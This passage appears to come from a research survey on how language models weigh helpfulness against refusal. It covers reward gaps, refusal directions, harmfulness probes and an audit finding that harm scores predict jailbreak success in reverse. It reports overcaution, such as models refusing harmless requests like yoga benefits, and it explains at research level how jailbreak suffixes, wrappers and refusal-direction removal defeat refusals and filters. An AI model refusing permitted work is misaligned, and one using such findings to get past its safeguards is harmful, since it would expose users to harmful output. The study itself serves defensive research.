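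A second test comes closer to measuring conflict because it used only harmful requests and examined how well the gap predicted which attacks succeeded. On Vicuna-13B, the gap had an AUROC of 0.97, with lower gaps predicting success. The target loss, −log π(y⁻|x), which measures only how unlikely the model is to write a chosen harmful answer, had an AUROC of 0.82. Nearly every prompt with a negative gap succeeded, but many prompts with a very low target loss failed.

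The difference is plausible because a prompt can make a particular harmful answer likely while leaving a refusal likely too, and the target loss does not measure how likely the refusal is.

However, some of the test prompts came from an automated search that minimises this gap. In the paper's main results, prompts from that search succeeded more often than those from the other method in the test, so the score may partly have distinguished prompts by the method that produced them. Xie and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases. The AUROC of 0.97, measured on a single model, therefore needs to be replicated with attacks not selected for a low gap and with a stricter judge.

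Zero does not seem to be the right threshold for every model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gap stayed positive for all the attacked prompts, yet the keyword method counted 4.8% of single attempts on the test requests as successes. Unless it was wrong about all of them, some attacks succeeded with a positive gap.

Xie and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the reference model for every model they attacked, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is not derived from Llama 2. For Mistral, the ratio π/π_ref therefore reflects every difference between two separately trained models, and the derivation of the implicit reward does not apply.

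The gap also depends on which two answers are compared, much as refusal log-odds depend on which tokens are listed. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers can have larger rewards. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average, a 200-token compliant answer has an implicit reward of 10 and a 20-token refusal has a reward of 1. The gap is then −9, even though the average increase per token is the same for both answers.

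### Conflict in reward models

A reward inferred from a finished model combines everything its developers trained it to do. Researchers can separate helpfulness from harmlessness by training a reward model on each. Tanwar and Atanasova did this with six small pretrained models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both together, using three random seeds each time, which gives the 54 reward models mentioned earlier.

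They then tested how often each reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. The table gives average accuracy on requests that a chat model should refuse and on harmless questions that sound alarming. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correct preference | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
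| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse a harmful XSTest request | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer a harmless XSTest question | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Models trained only for helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for almost every dangerous request, and those trained only for harmlessness preferred a refusal for almost every harmless question. The harmlessness models had probably learned to reward refusal whenever a topic sounded dangerous.

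Mixed training did not produce a consistent balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. On offensive requests, the mixed models did almost as well as the harmless-only ones, but on dangerous requests they still scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. The mixed training data included both of the smaller datasets, so a lack of examples cannot explain the weaker results.

When the mixed models were right, their scores were also closer to zero than those of the single-aim models, and the paper reports smaller margins between answers. In the formula for preference training, reducing the margin from 2 to 0.5 lowers the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer from 88% to 62%. A chat model trained on the smaller margin would be pushed less strongly towards the right answer.

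Tanwar and Atanasova trace part of the interference between helpfulness and harmlessness to neurons involved in both. The 10% of neurons with the highest average activation in the helpful-only model overlapped by about 50% with those in the harmless-only model, compared with 30% for a random selection from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons important for only one aim never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Some of this difference may arise because more neurons were switched off, since a 50% overlap between two equally large groups means there are twice as many shared neurons as neurons specific to either aim.

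To test whether the shared neurons carry conflicting information, researchers copied activations from the single-aim models into the mixed ones. They scored whether the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5 and random neurons scored +0.375. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.04 and +0.09. The evidence for a conflict inside the shared neurons therefore comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

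### Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

When a single reward model combines helpfulness and harmlessness, a small margin between two responses could mean that the two aims strongly favour different responses and nearly cancel out, or that neither aim strongly favours either response. Scoring each aim separately distinguishes these cases. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, in a study of which comparisons are most worth labelling.

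One of their prompts asks for a politician's home address. One answer supplies what it presents as the address, and the other declines.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| Declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Difference | +10.09 | −45.38 |

Suppose a developer combines the scores by giving helpfulness a weight w and harmlessness a weight 1 − w. Giving the address scores higher overall only if

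10.09w − 45.38(1 − w) > 0

which means that w must exceed 45.38/55.47, or about 0.82. With equal weights, declining wins easily.

The threshold depends on the scales of two separate reward models, and nobody has calibrated one scale to the other. If the helpfulness model ranked the answers the same way but gave scores twice as large, the difference would be 20.18 and the threshold would fall to 0.69, even though the answers were the same. So we can't conclude from the threshold that helpfulness would have to matter more than four times as much as harmlessness before the model should give the address.

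The extra size of the harmlessness difference may not mean much either. Vu and colleagues use the preference formula to turn score differences into labels. A difference of 10.09 gives a probability above 99.99% that the first answer is labelled "more helpful", and a difference of 45.38 makes the harmlessness label practically certain too. The labels would hardly change if the larger difference were 15 instead of 45.

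Dividing each difference by the typical spread of that score over many answers would make the two more comparable. The developer would still have to decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth.

### Real and avoidable trade-offs

In the address example, the information that would satisfy the request also causes the harm. No rewording can do one without the other, so this is a real trade-off.

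Other conflicts arise only because the comparison leaves out a better answer. Vu and colleagues score three refusals to help with a phishing website.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and offers help with collecting data legitimately | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| Refuses and warns of legal consequences | −5.06 | 18.50 |
| Refuses and calls phishing a crime | −10.50 | 11.44 |

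The offer of legitimate help scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness than the legal warning and 6.19 lower on harmlessness, which Vu and colleagues count as an informative conflict. The offer has the higher combined score whenever the helpfulness weight is above 0.27. It also scores higher on both aims than the refusal that calls phishing a crime, so that comparison shows no conflict. Since the two plain refusals differ mainly in wording, the apparent loss of harmlessness depends on which one the researcher chooses.

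A developer who considers only a full answer and a plain refusal has to choose between being helpful and avoiding harm. A refusal that offers a safe alternative recovers much of the helpfulness without carrying out the harmful request. A good measure of conflict should therefore compare the best available compliant answer with the best available refusal.

The preferred answer also depends on how a developer combines the scores. Huang and colleagues' harmlessness-first ranking would select the legal warning, because 18.50 is higher than 12.31. A rule that requires a harmlessness score above zero and then selects the most helpful answer would select the offer of legitimate help. In the address example, the same rule would select the answer that declines. This rule doesn't require converting one scale to the other, although someone still has to set the minimum.

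Some conflicts are only noise. For the address request, two refusals with the same ending differ by −0.25 on helpfulness and +2.69 on harmlessness. The opposite signs meet the paper's definition of a conflict, but a helpfulness difference of 0.25 corresponds to only a 56% to 44% preference. Requiring a minimum difference on both scores would exclude such cases.

This makes it hard to say how common real trade-offs are. In a dataset labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, 50% to 60% of the pairs that Vu and colleagues selected for labelling were conflicts. That figure mixes real, avoidable and accidental conflicts. It also isn't the rate for the whole dataset, because their selection method favours pairs on which the model cannot satisfy both aims.

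Excluding all conflicting pairs and filling the same labelling budget with others lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. So a model can learn something useful from conflicting pairs, perhaps including how to refuse while still being helpful. For the safety dataset, though, the average reward adds raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so it has the same calibration problem as the weighting example.

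### Access, sign and comparison between models

| | Refusal log-odds | Reward gap | Separate reward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Probabilities of the first token | Probabilities of two answers under two models | Text of the answers and two reward models |
| Meaning of the sign | Positive: a refusal token is more likely than any other opening | Negative: training favoured the harmful answer | Opposite signs: the aims prefer different answers |
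| Main choice by the researcher | List of refusal tokens | Reference model and pair of answers | Reward models and pair of answers |
| Comparison between chat models | Weak, since lists and habits of wording differ | Weak, since references and answer lengths differ | Better, if the same reward models score every answer |

Refusal log-odds take the least computation, since they require only a single pass through the network and no generated text. The reward gap requires the probability of each answer under the model before and after alignment training, and many developers do not release the earlier version. Separate reward scores require only the model's answers, so they can be computed even for a closed model.

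The reward scores measure how two external reward models rate an answer, not how likely the chat model was to write it. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores can therefore favour different answers to a jailbreak prompt even when the chat model is certain to refuse. Log-odds and the reward gap do depend on the chat model's own probabilities, but each gives only the balance between the tendencies to comply and to refuse, so a value near zero can occur when both are strong or both are weak.

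To compare models, researchers could sample full answers from each one and record how often it refuses at each level of the score. These refusal rates would be comparable between models even though the raw scores are not. For example, a score of −1 might correspond to a 30% refusal rate in one model and 60% in another.

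## How the conflict is resolved inside the network

Refusal log-odds cannot show whether the tendencies to comply and to refuse are both strong or both weak, but examining the network's internal calculations may. If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, a refusal signal should be active but outweighed, whereas the signal should be weak or missing if the prompt never triggered a refusal.

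### A conflict made in the laboratory

Jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary prompts in many ways, which makes the effect of a conflict hard to isolate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, created a simpler conflict. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", truthfully in one word, but without saying a forbidden word. The instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida", and the rest of the prompt is identical. These prompts are much more closely matched than the jailbreak prompt and the message "Hi" that Liu and colleagues compared.

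The researchers measured the log-odds of the correct answer, which show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. An increase in probability from 99% to 99.9999% is less than one percentage point, but it requires the answer's logit to rise by 9.2 if the other logits stay the same.

On average, forbidding the correct answer divided its odds by more than 1,000. A drop of that size would lower the model's probability of saying "California" from 99% to about 8%.

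The choice of prompts probably explains part of this. Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model completed correctly with a probability above 50% when there was no conflict, and only prompts on which the prohibition cut the odds of the correct answer at least a hundredfold. Their results therefore show how Llama-2 suppresses an answer when the prohibition has a strong effect, but they don't measure how often a prohibition works.

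### Which components suppress the answer

Before a model computes its logits, it adds up the outputs of many components. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 1,057 of them. Of these, 1,024 are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 32 are MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. The remaining one is the token's initial representation.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used patching. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt, then took one component's output from the run with the conflict and put it into the run without one:

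effect = log-odds with one output replaced − log-odds with none replaced

A large negative effect means that the component accounts for much of the suppression. The researchers ranked all 1,057 components by this effect and replaced them cumulatively, starting with the most suppressive. Replacing the first 35, which were 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs, lowered the odds of the correct answer as much as replacing all of them. The number was 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so it hardly depends on model size.

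The method counts only what each component adds directly to the final sum, not its influence on later components. It would therefore miss any component that detects the conflict and passes this information to the 35. Those 35 components are enough to carry out the suppression, but others may be needed to start it.

The 35 heads are also surprisingly varied. The ten most important gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. The top head gave it 57.1%, and the twelfth gave it 0.04%. One head outside the 35 attended more to the forbidden word than the twelfth did and had a stronger built-in tendency to suppress whatever word it attends to, so these properties alone could not have identified the responsible heads. Despite "a moderate amount of effort", the team could not fully explain what determines where even one suppressing head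 attends.

Two findings suggest that the prohibition competes with the model's usual recall of the answer. First, the suppressing heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, so their behaviour depends on what the model would otherwise answer as well as on the prohibition. Second, the wrong answer is typically the most likely word that isn't a close variant of the correct one. For example, if the most likely words without a conflict are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model typically answers "Tennis" once "Football" is forbidden. It seems to recall the sport as usual, then suppress the correct word and its close variants.

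The suppression can also occur without a conflict. One head tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave the correct completion of the Golden Gate Bridge statement a probability of 96.3%. Describing the assistant as "from California" lowered this to 17.7%, a roughly 120-fold drop in the odds. Restoring the normal output of the top suppressing head raised the probability to 37.3%, and restoring the top three heads and four MLPs raised it to 94.3%. The same method worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers did not find a version that worked on the largest one.

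This failure resembles an over-refusal triggered by an alarming word. It also means that activity in the suppressing heads does not prove there is a conflict.

### Facts against counterfactual statements

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied a different conflict, between what a model learned in training and what the prompt tells it. In each prompt they redefined a fact, for example by stating that Google developed the iPhone, then had the model complete the same sentence. The model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They used 10,000 such prompts, all based on facts that the model completes correctly without the redefinition.

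GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, favoured the counterfactual word in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times larger, did so in about 70%.

The researchers tracked the two competing words through the network by converting the state after each layer into logits, as if the network ended there. In GPT-2, the logits of both words rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the counterfactual word's logit began to exceed the other's after the fifth layer. Recording both logits shows that both candidates are strong, which the difference between them alone would not show. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion is less reliable in early layers.

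Two attention heads supplied about 70% of the support for the factual answer in GPT-2. Both attended mainly to the counterfactual word ("Google") and lowered its logit, rather than raising the logit of the factual answer ("Apple"). Switching off both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the counterfactual word by five raised the share to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

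In both studies, a few heads attend to a word in the prompt and make the model less likely to repeat it. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier work had identified their two heads as suppressing copying in GPT-2 small. These heads may therefore belong to a general mechanism against repetition that happens to help the factual answer, not one that weighs facts against instructions.

### From forbidden words to jailbreaks

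Both experiments show two active tendencies, but their designs nearly guarantee this. The researchers selected facts the model knew, then added an instruction or statement that favoured a different answer. A study of jailbreaks has to test whether the tendency to refuse is active at all.

The prohibition also comes from a different source. In *Forbidden Facts*, it comes from a word in the prompt, and many of the suppressing heads attend to that word. A chat model's reluctance to help with a burglary comes from training, and the prompt usually contains no forbidden word for a head to attend to. GPT-2 and Pythia had no safety training, so results from these models are not direct evidence about refusal.

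Refusal suppression, the attack that tells a model not to use the usual wording of refusals, most closely matches the forbidden-fact setup, with the refusal as the forbidden answer. If the same mechanism operates, the attack should make the listed openings and similar ones less likely, and the model should use the next most likely opening. That could be a refusal in different words or the start of a harmful answer, depending on the prompt. Patching on matched prompts could test this, but neither team tried it.

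### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. They computed this direction at many places in the network and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour.

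Removing the selected direction from a model's hidden states made it answer many harmful requests that it normally refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, whereas a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests would show only a correlation.

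Removing the direction had little effect on general abilities. Scores on exam questions and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, consistently fell.

The evidence that refusal depends on this direction alone is weaker for Llama-2. The 70-billion-parameter version was tested on 159 harmful requests with the direction removed. It gave harmful answers to 62.9% of them without a system prompt, but to 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 79.2% without a system prompt and 78.0% with one. With its default prompt, Llama-2 can evidently still avoid most harmful answers after the direction is removed, so something else in the model must contribute to refusal.

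A direction that controls refusal may be where the conflict is resolved, or it may only carry the result of earlier processing. Arditi and colleagues examined how a jailbreak affects this direction in Qwen 1.8B, using one adversarial suffix, a string of text added to a request. On 128 harmful requests, the hidden states normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did with a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the states for harmless requests.

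The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. The model therefore seems to have barely produced a refusal signal, rather than producing a strong one that was overridden. Competing objectives could still explain the result if the conflict happens earlier in the network and the direction shows only its outcome. Results from one suffix on one small model cannot settle this.

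It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They also note that Zou and colleagues had earlier found a representation of harmfulness that adversarial suffixes barely changed. These results are compatible if a model represents harm and refusal separately.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this by reading hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that the chat software adds between the request and the answer. Arditi and colleagues had looked only at the markers.

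One study separated harm from refusal by examining the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the model's internal states for these mistakes were mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the markers that follow it, they were grouped by whether the model refused. The pattern held in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although in Llama-2 it appeared only in later layers.

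They turned this into a harmfulness score, using the state h at the end of the request and the average states μ for harmful and harmless requests:

harmfulness = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point the same way and 0 for states at right angles. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful examples than the harmless ones. The refusal score is calculated the same way at the end of the markers, using averages for refused and accepted requests. Together, the two scores can identify prompts that the model represents as harmful but does not refuse.

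The difference between the average states also gives a harmfulness direction. On Llama-3, adding it made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. To find out whether the two directions do the same thing, the researchers asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless prompt changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

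The result for harmfulness is convincing because the direction that normally causes refusals produced an agreeable word here. The result for refusal is weaker because "No" is itself a refusing word. A direction that promotes refusal might therefore keep the answer at "No" even if the model's assessment of the prompt had changed. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

The harmfulness score can also show what happens in successful jailbreaks. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that had a positive score even though the model answered them.

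| Type of prompt | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain request | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

With suffixes, the models nearly always recognised harm, but their refusal scores were generally negative. They seem to have failed at the step from recognising harm to refusing, rather than forming a strong refusal that was then overridden. The pressure to comply may have blocked that step, as competing objectives would suggest, or safety training may not have taught the models to refuse harmful prompts of this form.

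Persuasion, which rewrites the request to make it sound justified, sometimes changed the model's assessment of harm. On Llama-2, more than half of the successful persuasion prompts looked harmless by this score, so the model may have had little tendency to refuse them in the first place. The same may be true of the many plain requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 answered without detecting harm.

The table includes only prompts that succeeded, so it cannot be used to test whether either score predicts success. Such a test also needs failed attempts, which Luo and colleagues included in their audit of jailbreak outcomes. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, the models began to comply, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The team reports similar results for the refusal representation, which suggests that a model can stop refusing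 without much change in its refusal score.

### Are the two decisions independent?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *LLM-VA*. At each layer of 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one classifier to separate harmful from harmless inputs and another to separate answered from refused ones. The two classifiers' directions were nearly at right angles throughout. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between their own two directions in Llama-2, or an angle of about 84°.

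Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to answer is independent of whether the input is safe. They suggest that this comes from training helpfulness and harmlessness as largely separate objectives. If they are right, many jailbreaks involve no conflict between helpfulness and refusal, because the model's assessment of safety has little influence on its decision to answer.

However, right angles do not imply independence. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, one for safety and one for answering, and that harmful requests lie near (−1, −1) and harmless ones near (1, 1). The two axes are at right angles, yet knowing one coordinate tells you the other. In general, for unit directions a and b, the covariance of the two readings is

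Cov(a · h, b · h) = aᵀ Σ b

where Σ describes how the hidden states vary. At right angles this is guaranteed to be zero only if the states vary equally in all directions, which they rarely do in a trained network. In fact, chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two decisions must be closely related in ordinary use.

The data may also exaggerate the separation, because the harmless inputs used to show the right angles came from a collection designed to provoke over-refusal. Models answer these inputs less often than they answer typical harmless ones.

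The team's intervention provides better evidence. They adjusted the weights so that a model's tendency to answer followed its assessment of safety. The average F1 score on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests rose from 0.56 to 0.77. This score falls when a model refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones. Both kinds of error became less common on average, and the models kept about 96% of their performance on other tasks. If helpfulness and refusal could only be traded against each other, reducing one error should have increased the other. But each result comes from a single run, another method did better on four of the 12 models, and performance varied on datasets not used in training.

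### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a mathematical explanation of why this separation is hard to remove. They treat a prompt as a list of numbers that can change gradually, rather than as a sequence of words. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to these numbers that makes the model more likely to answer without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful.

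In the simplest case, let g be the input change that most increases the tendency to answer, and let u, with length 1, be the only direction that affects how harmful the request seems. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after removing the part along u:

R = g − (g · u)u

If g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), R is (0, 4), so changing the second number makes an answer more likely without affecting how harmful the request seems to the model. If g is (3, 0) instead, R is (0, 0), and only a change in how harmful the request seems can affect refusal.

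Chen, Liu and Cao trace R to different parts of the network. One contribution, the terminal source, is the part of the final choice between answering and refusing that the model's interpretation of harm cannot explain. Others come from the network's fixed structure, such as the steps that rescale hidden states. To make R zero, the attention layers and MLPs would have to cancel all these contributions near harmful inputs. But these layers also produce answers to harmless requests, and that may require them to behave differently.

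The proof that these demands can conflict uses a property of real-analytic functions, which are very smooth. If two such functions are equal throughout one small region, they are equal throughout any connected region that contains it and where both are defined. Cancelling R exactly near harmful inputs therefore also determines what the layers do near harmless inputs. If good answers to harmless inputs require the layers to do anything else, no setting of the weights can meet both demands.

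The theorem applies only to models that meet its condition. The paper does not prove that real models do, and it notes that a partial reduction in R may be enough for safety. A real-analytic function can also closely approximate behavior that it cannot match exactly. For example, 1 / (1 + exp(−100x)) cannot be exactly 0 on one interval and exactly 1 on another, but it is within 0.00005 of 0 for every x below −0.1 and within 0.00005 of 1 for every x above 0.1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it does not estimate the size. The small rise in over-refusal during Llama-3.1's training suggests that the trade-off can be small.

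The experiments used five recent open models and five kinds of attack, with 100 pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks for each combination of model and attack. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering between the refused request and the jailbreak, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. The paper suggests that this helps explain competing-objectives attacks, which would influence the decision to answer through factors other than the harmful request.

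Their choice of u makes the result less surprising. They had no independent measure of how harmful the model represented a prompt as being, so they assumed that everything affecting refusal on the plain request did so through harmfulness. This makes R zero for the plain request by definition. They also gave u no component at the positions where the jailbreak adds text, so any influence of that text counts as an escape. The experiments show that added text can shift the model towards answering, but they don't show that the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' harmfulness score could provide that check.

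Even with such a check, a refusal-escape direction would not show whether answering and refusing competed or refusal was never triggered, because it describes a change in the balance between them. That change could come from a stronger pull towards answering or a weaker refusal signal. Chen, Liu and Cao also studied only successful jailbreaks, and they leave comparisons with failed attempts and harmless prompt changes to future work.

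## Do the measures predict which jailbreaks succeed?

Researchers usually test a measure by checking whether it separates two groups of prompts, and the choice of groups limits what they can conclude. Harmful-request detection separates requests for harmful help from harmless requests. Jailbreak detection separates jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. Success prediction uses only harmful requests and separates the jailbreak prompts that work from those that fail.

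A score can work well for one of these tasks and be useless for the others. For example, a detector that responds only to unreadable text would flag nearly every GCG prompt, so it would be good at jailbreak detection. But it would give a burglary request and a cake recipe request the same score if the same unreadable text followed both, and it would not show whether the model would answer.

### What the existing tests compared

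| Measure | Groups compared | Task the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Index | Jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts | Jailbreak detection |
| Probability of the top first token | Jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts | Jailbreak detection, on some models |
| Refusal log-odds | Plain harmful and harmless requests | Harmful-request detection |
| Zeng and colleagues' hidden-state score | Plain harmful and harmless requests | Harmful-request detection |
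| Zhao, Huang and colleagues' harmfulness score | Harmful and harmless requests, then successful jailbreaks alone | Harmful-request detection |
| Reward gap | Successful and failed attacks on Vicuna-13B | Success prediction, on one model |

Direct evidence supports only the reward gap as a predictor of jailbreak success, and some of the prompts used to test it came from a search that minimised the gap. Explicit self-judgement and the disclaimer probability don't belong in the table because they can be measured only after the model has produced at least part of its answer. They detect jailbreaks that have already succeeded or are succeeding.

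A measure that detects jailbreaks can also be mistaken for one that detects harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, their harm score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when they encoded both groups. In the first comparison, a simple statistic of how varied a prompt's characters are, computed without a language model, reached an AUROC of at least 0.997.

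The published plots of the Competitive Index have the same weakness as the first comparison, since only the harmful requests come with jailbreak text.

### A matched test of success prediction

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, an August 2026 audit, Luo and colleagues directly tested whether the measures predict which jailbreaks succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests. Each goal appeared once as a plain request and once inside one of five fixed jailbreak texts, which they call wrappers. Harmful and harmless goals had the same wrappers, so a score could not do well just by detecting a wrapper.

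Their main score is based on attention to three learned vectors, which they insert into the part of the input that holds the system prompt. They record how much attention 20 selected heads give those vectors from the last position of the prompt, and a classifier converts this into a score from 0 to 1. They trained the classifier to separate 1,000 safe prompts from 1,000 harmful ones, so it detects harmful intent. Its AUROC was 0.985 on other prompts from the same source.

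The inserted vectors let the researchers read the signal at a fixed position. Without them, a wrapper could change that position as well as the prompt's content. The main target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated its answers without the vectors at temperature zero, and Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not.

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals that received a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
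| AUROC for separating harmful from harmless goals | 0.936 | 0.803 |

The wrappers made the attacks more successful and the requests harder to recognise as harmful. The published effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score only for the harmful goals, by about 0.22, and raised it for the harmless goals by about 0.03.

Among the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the harm score had an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.109 to 0.343. Failed attacks therefore usually had higher scores than successful ones.

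The reversal also appears without the wrappers. On the plain harmful requests the AUROC was 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. Of the 95 goals that failed as plain requests, 23 succeeded once wrapped, and those 23 tended to score lower than the other 72, with an AUROC of 0.254.

The size of the fall in the score from the plain to the wrapped prompt was much less informative than how harmful the wrapped prompt looked. When the researchers used the fall to predict the 23 new successes, the AUROC was 0.421.

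### The same reversal in other signals

The result could have been a peculiarity of the inserted vectors, so the researchers repeated the test with other signals on the same prompts.

| Signal | AUROC for harmful intent, wrapped | AUROC for success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to rare tokens instead | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.751 | 0.149 |
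| Attention to the whole system region | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusal and agreement logits | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3, given the prompt | 0.840 | 0.507 |

All five signals from inside the model show the reversal. Llama Guard, a separate model, detects harmful requests at least as well as these signals do, but its classification of a prompt is almost unrelated to whether Llama-3.1 will answer it.

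The audit's closest measure to refusal log-odds is the difference between refusal and agreement logits. At every layer, the researchers subtracted the average logit of six agreeable words from the average logit of eight refusing words. They then trained a classifier on harmful-intent labels to combine the layers, so the AUROC of 0.248 measures the performance of a harm detector built from these differences. Refusal log-odds read from the final layer, with no training on harm labels, could perform differently.

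Wrappers also make prompts longer, which could reduce the attention left for any fixed position. Attention to the system region fell from 0.383 to 0.225 of the total. But the reversal remained, with an AUROC of 0.351, when the researchers divided by that total and retrained the classifier. Prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in the score.

### What the reversal means for a filter

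An AUROC of 0.220 is well below the chance level of 0.5, so the score does predict success, but in reverse. If we treat low scores as the sign of a likely success, the AUROC becomes 0.78. This is the expected direction for a measure of the tendency to refuse, since the attacks that meet the weakest refusal should succeed most often. It is a problem for anyone who treats a high harm score as a warning that an attack will work, as a filter that blocks the highest scores does.

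Luo and colleagues simulated such a filter. They used harmless prompts to set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and measured a rate of 5.7% on a separate sample.

| | Nominal 5% false alarms | Nominal 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks blocked | 42.5% | 80.8% |
| Successful attacks blocked | 14.8% | 29.6% |
| Successful attacks remaining, of 27 | 23 | 19 |

The filter mostly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway. Among the harmful prompts that pass the 5% filter, the success rate is 35.4%, compared with 27% before filtering. The filter still reduces the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23, and it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as blocking prompts at random with the same number of false alarms.

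The researchers attribute 24% of the filter's failures at that setting to the reversed ranking, 53% to prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and 23% to the general effect of wrapping on the scores. At the 10% setting, the share due to the reversed ranking rises to 53%.

Blocking the prompts with the lowest scores instead would not work, because ordinary harmless prompts also score low. A defender would need to recognise the harmful requests first and then estimate which of them the model is likely to answer.

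### Training a predictor on outcomes

The same internal signals can predict which attacks succeed when researchers train a classifier to do so. Luo and colleagues trained a new one on their attention measurements, using labels for successful and failed attacks. They kept all versions of each goal in the same data split, so the classifier could not do well by memorizing goals. On wrapped harmful prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harm score.

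Some wrappers succeed more often than others, so a classifier could do fairly well just by identifying the wrapper. The researchers tested this with a baseline that used each wrapper's success rate. The baseline's AUROC was about 0.77, which is 0.156 lower than the classifier's, so recognising the wrapper explains much of the classifier's performance but not all. The classifier still reached 0.875 on wrappers that were not in its training data.

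The result was weaker on WildJailbreak, a collection of more varied adversarial requests. The same procedure gave an AUROC of 0.725 on 350 of its prompts, 133 of which succeeded. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651. The internal signals therefore predict success better than the words alone, but the estimated advantage is only 0.077 (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.139).

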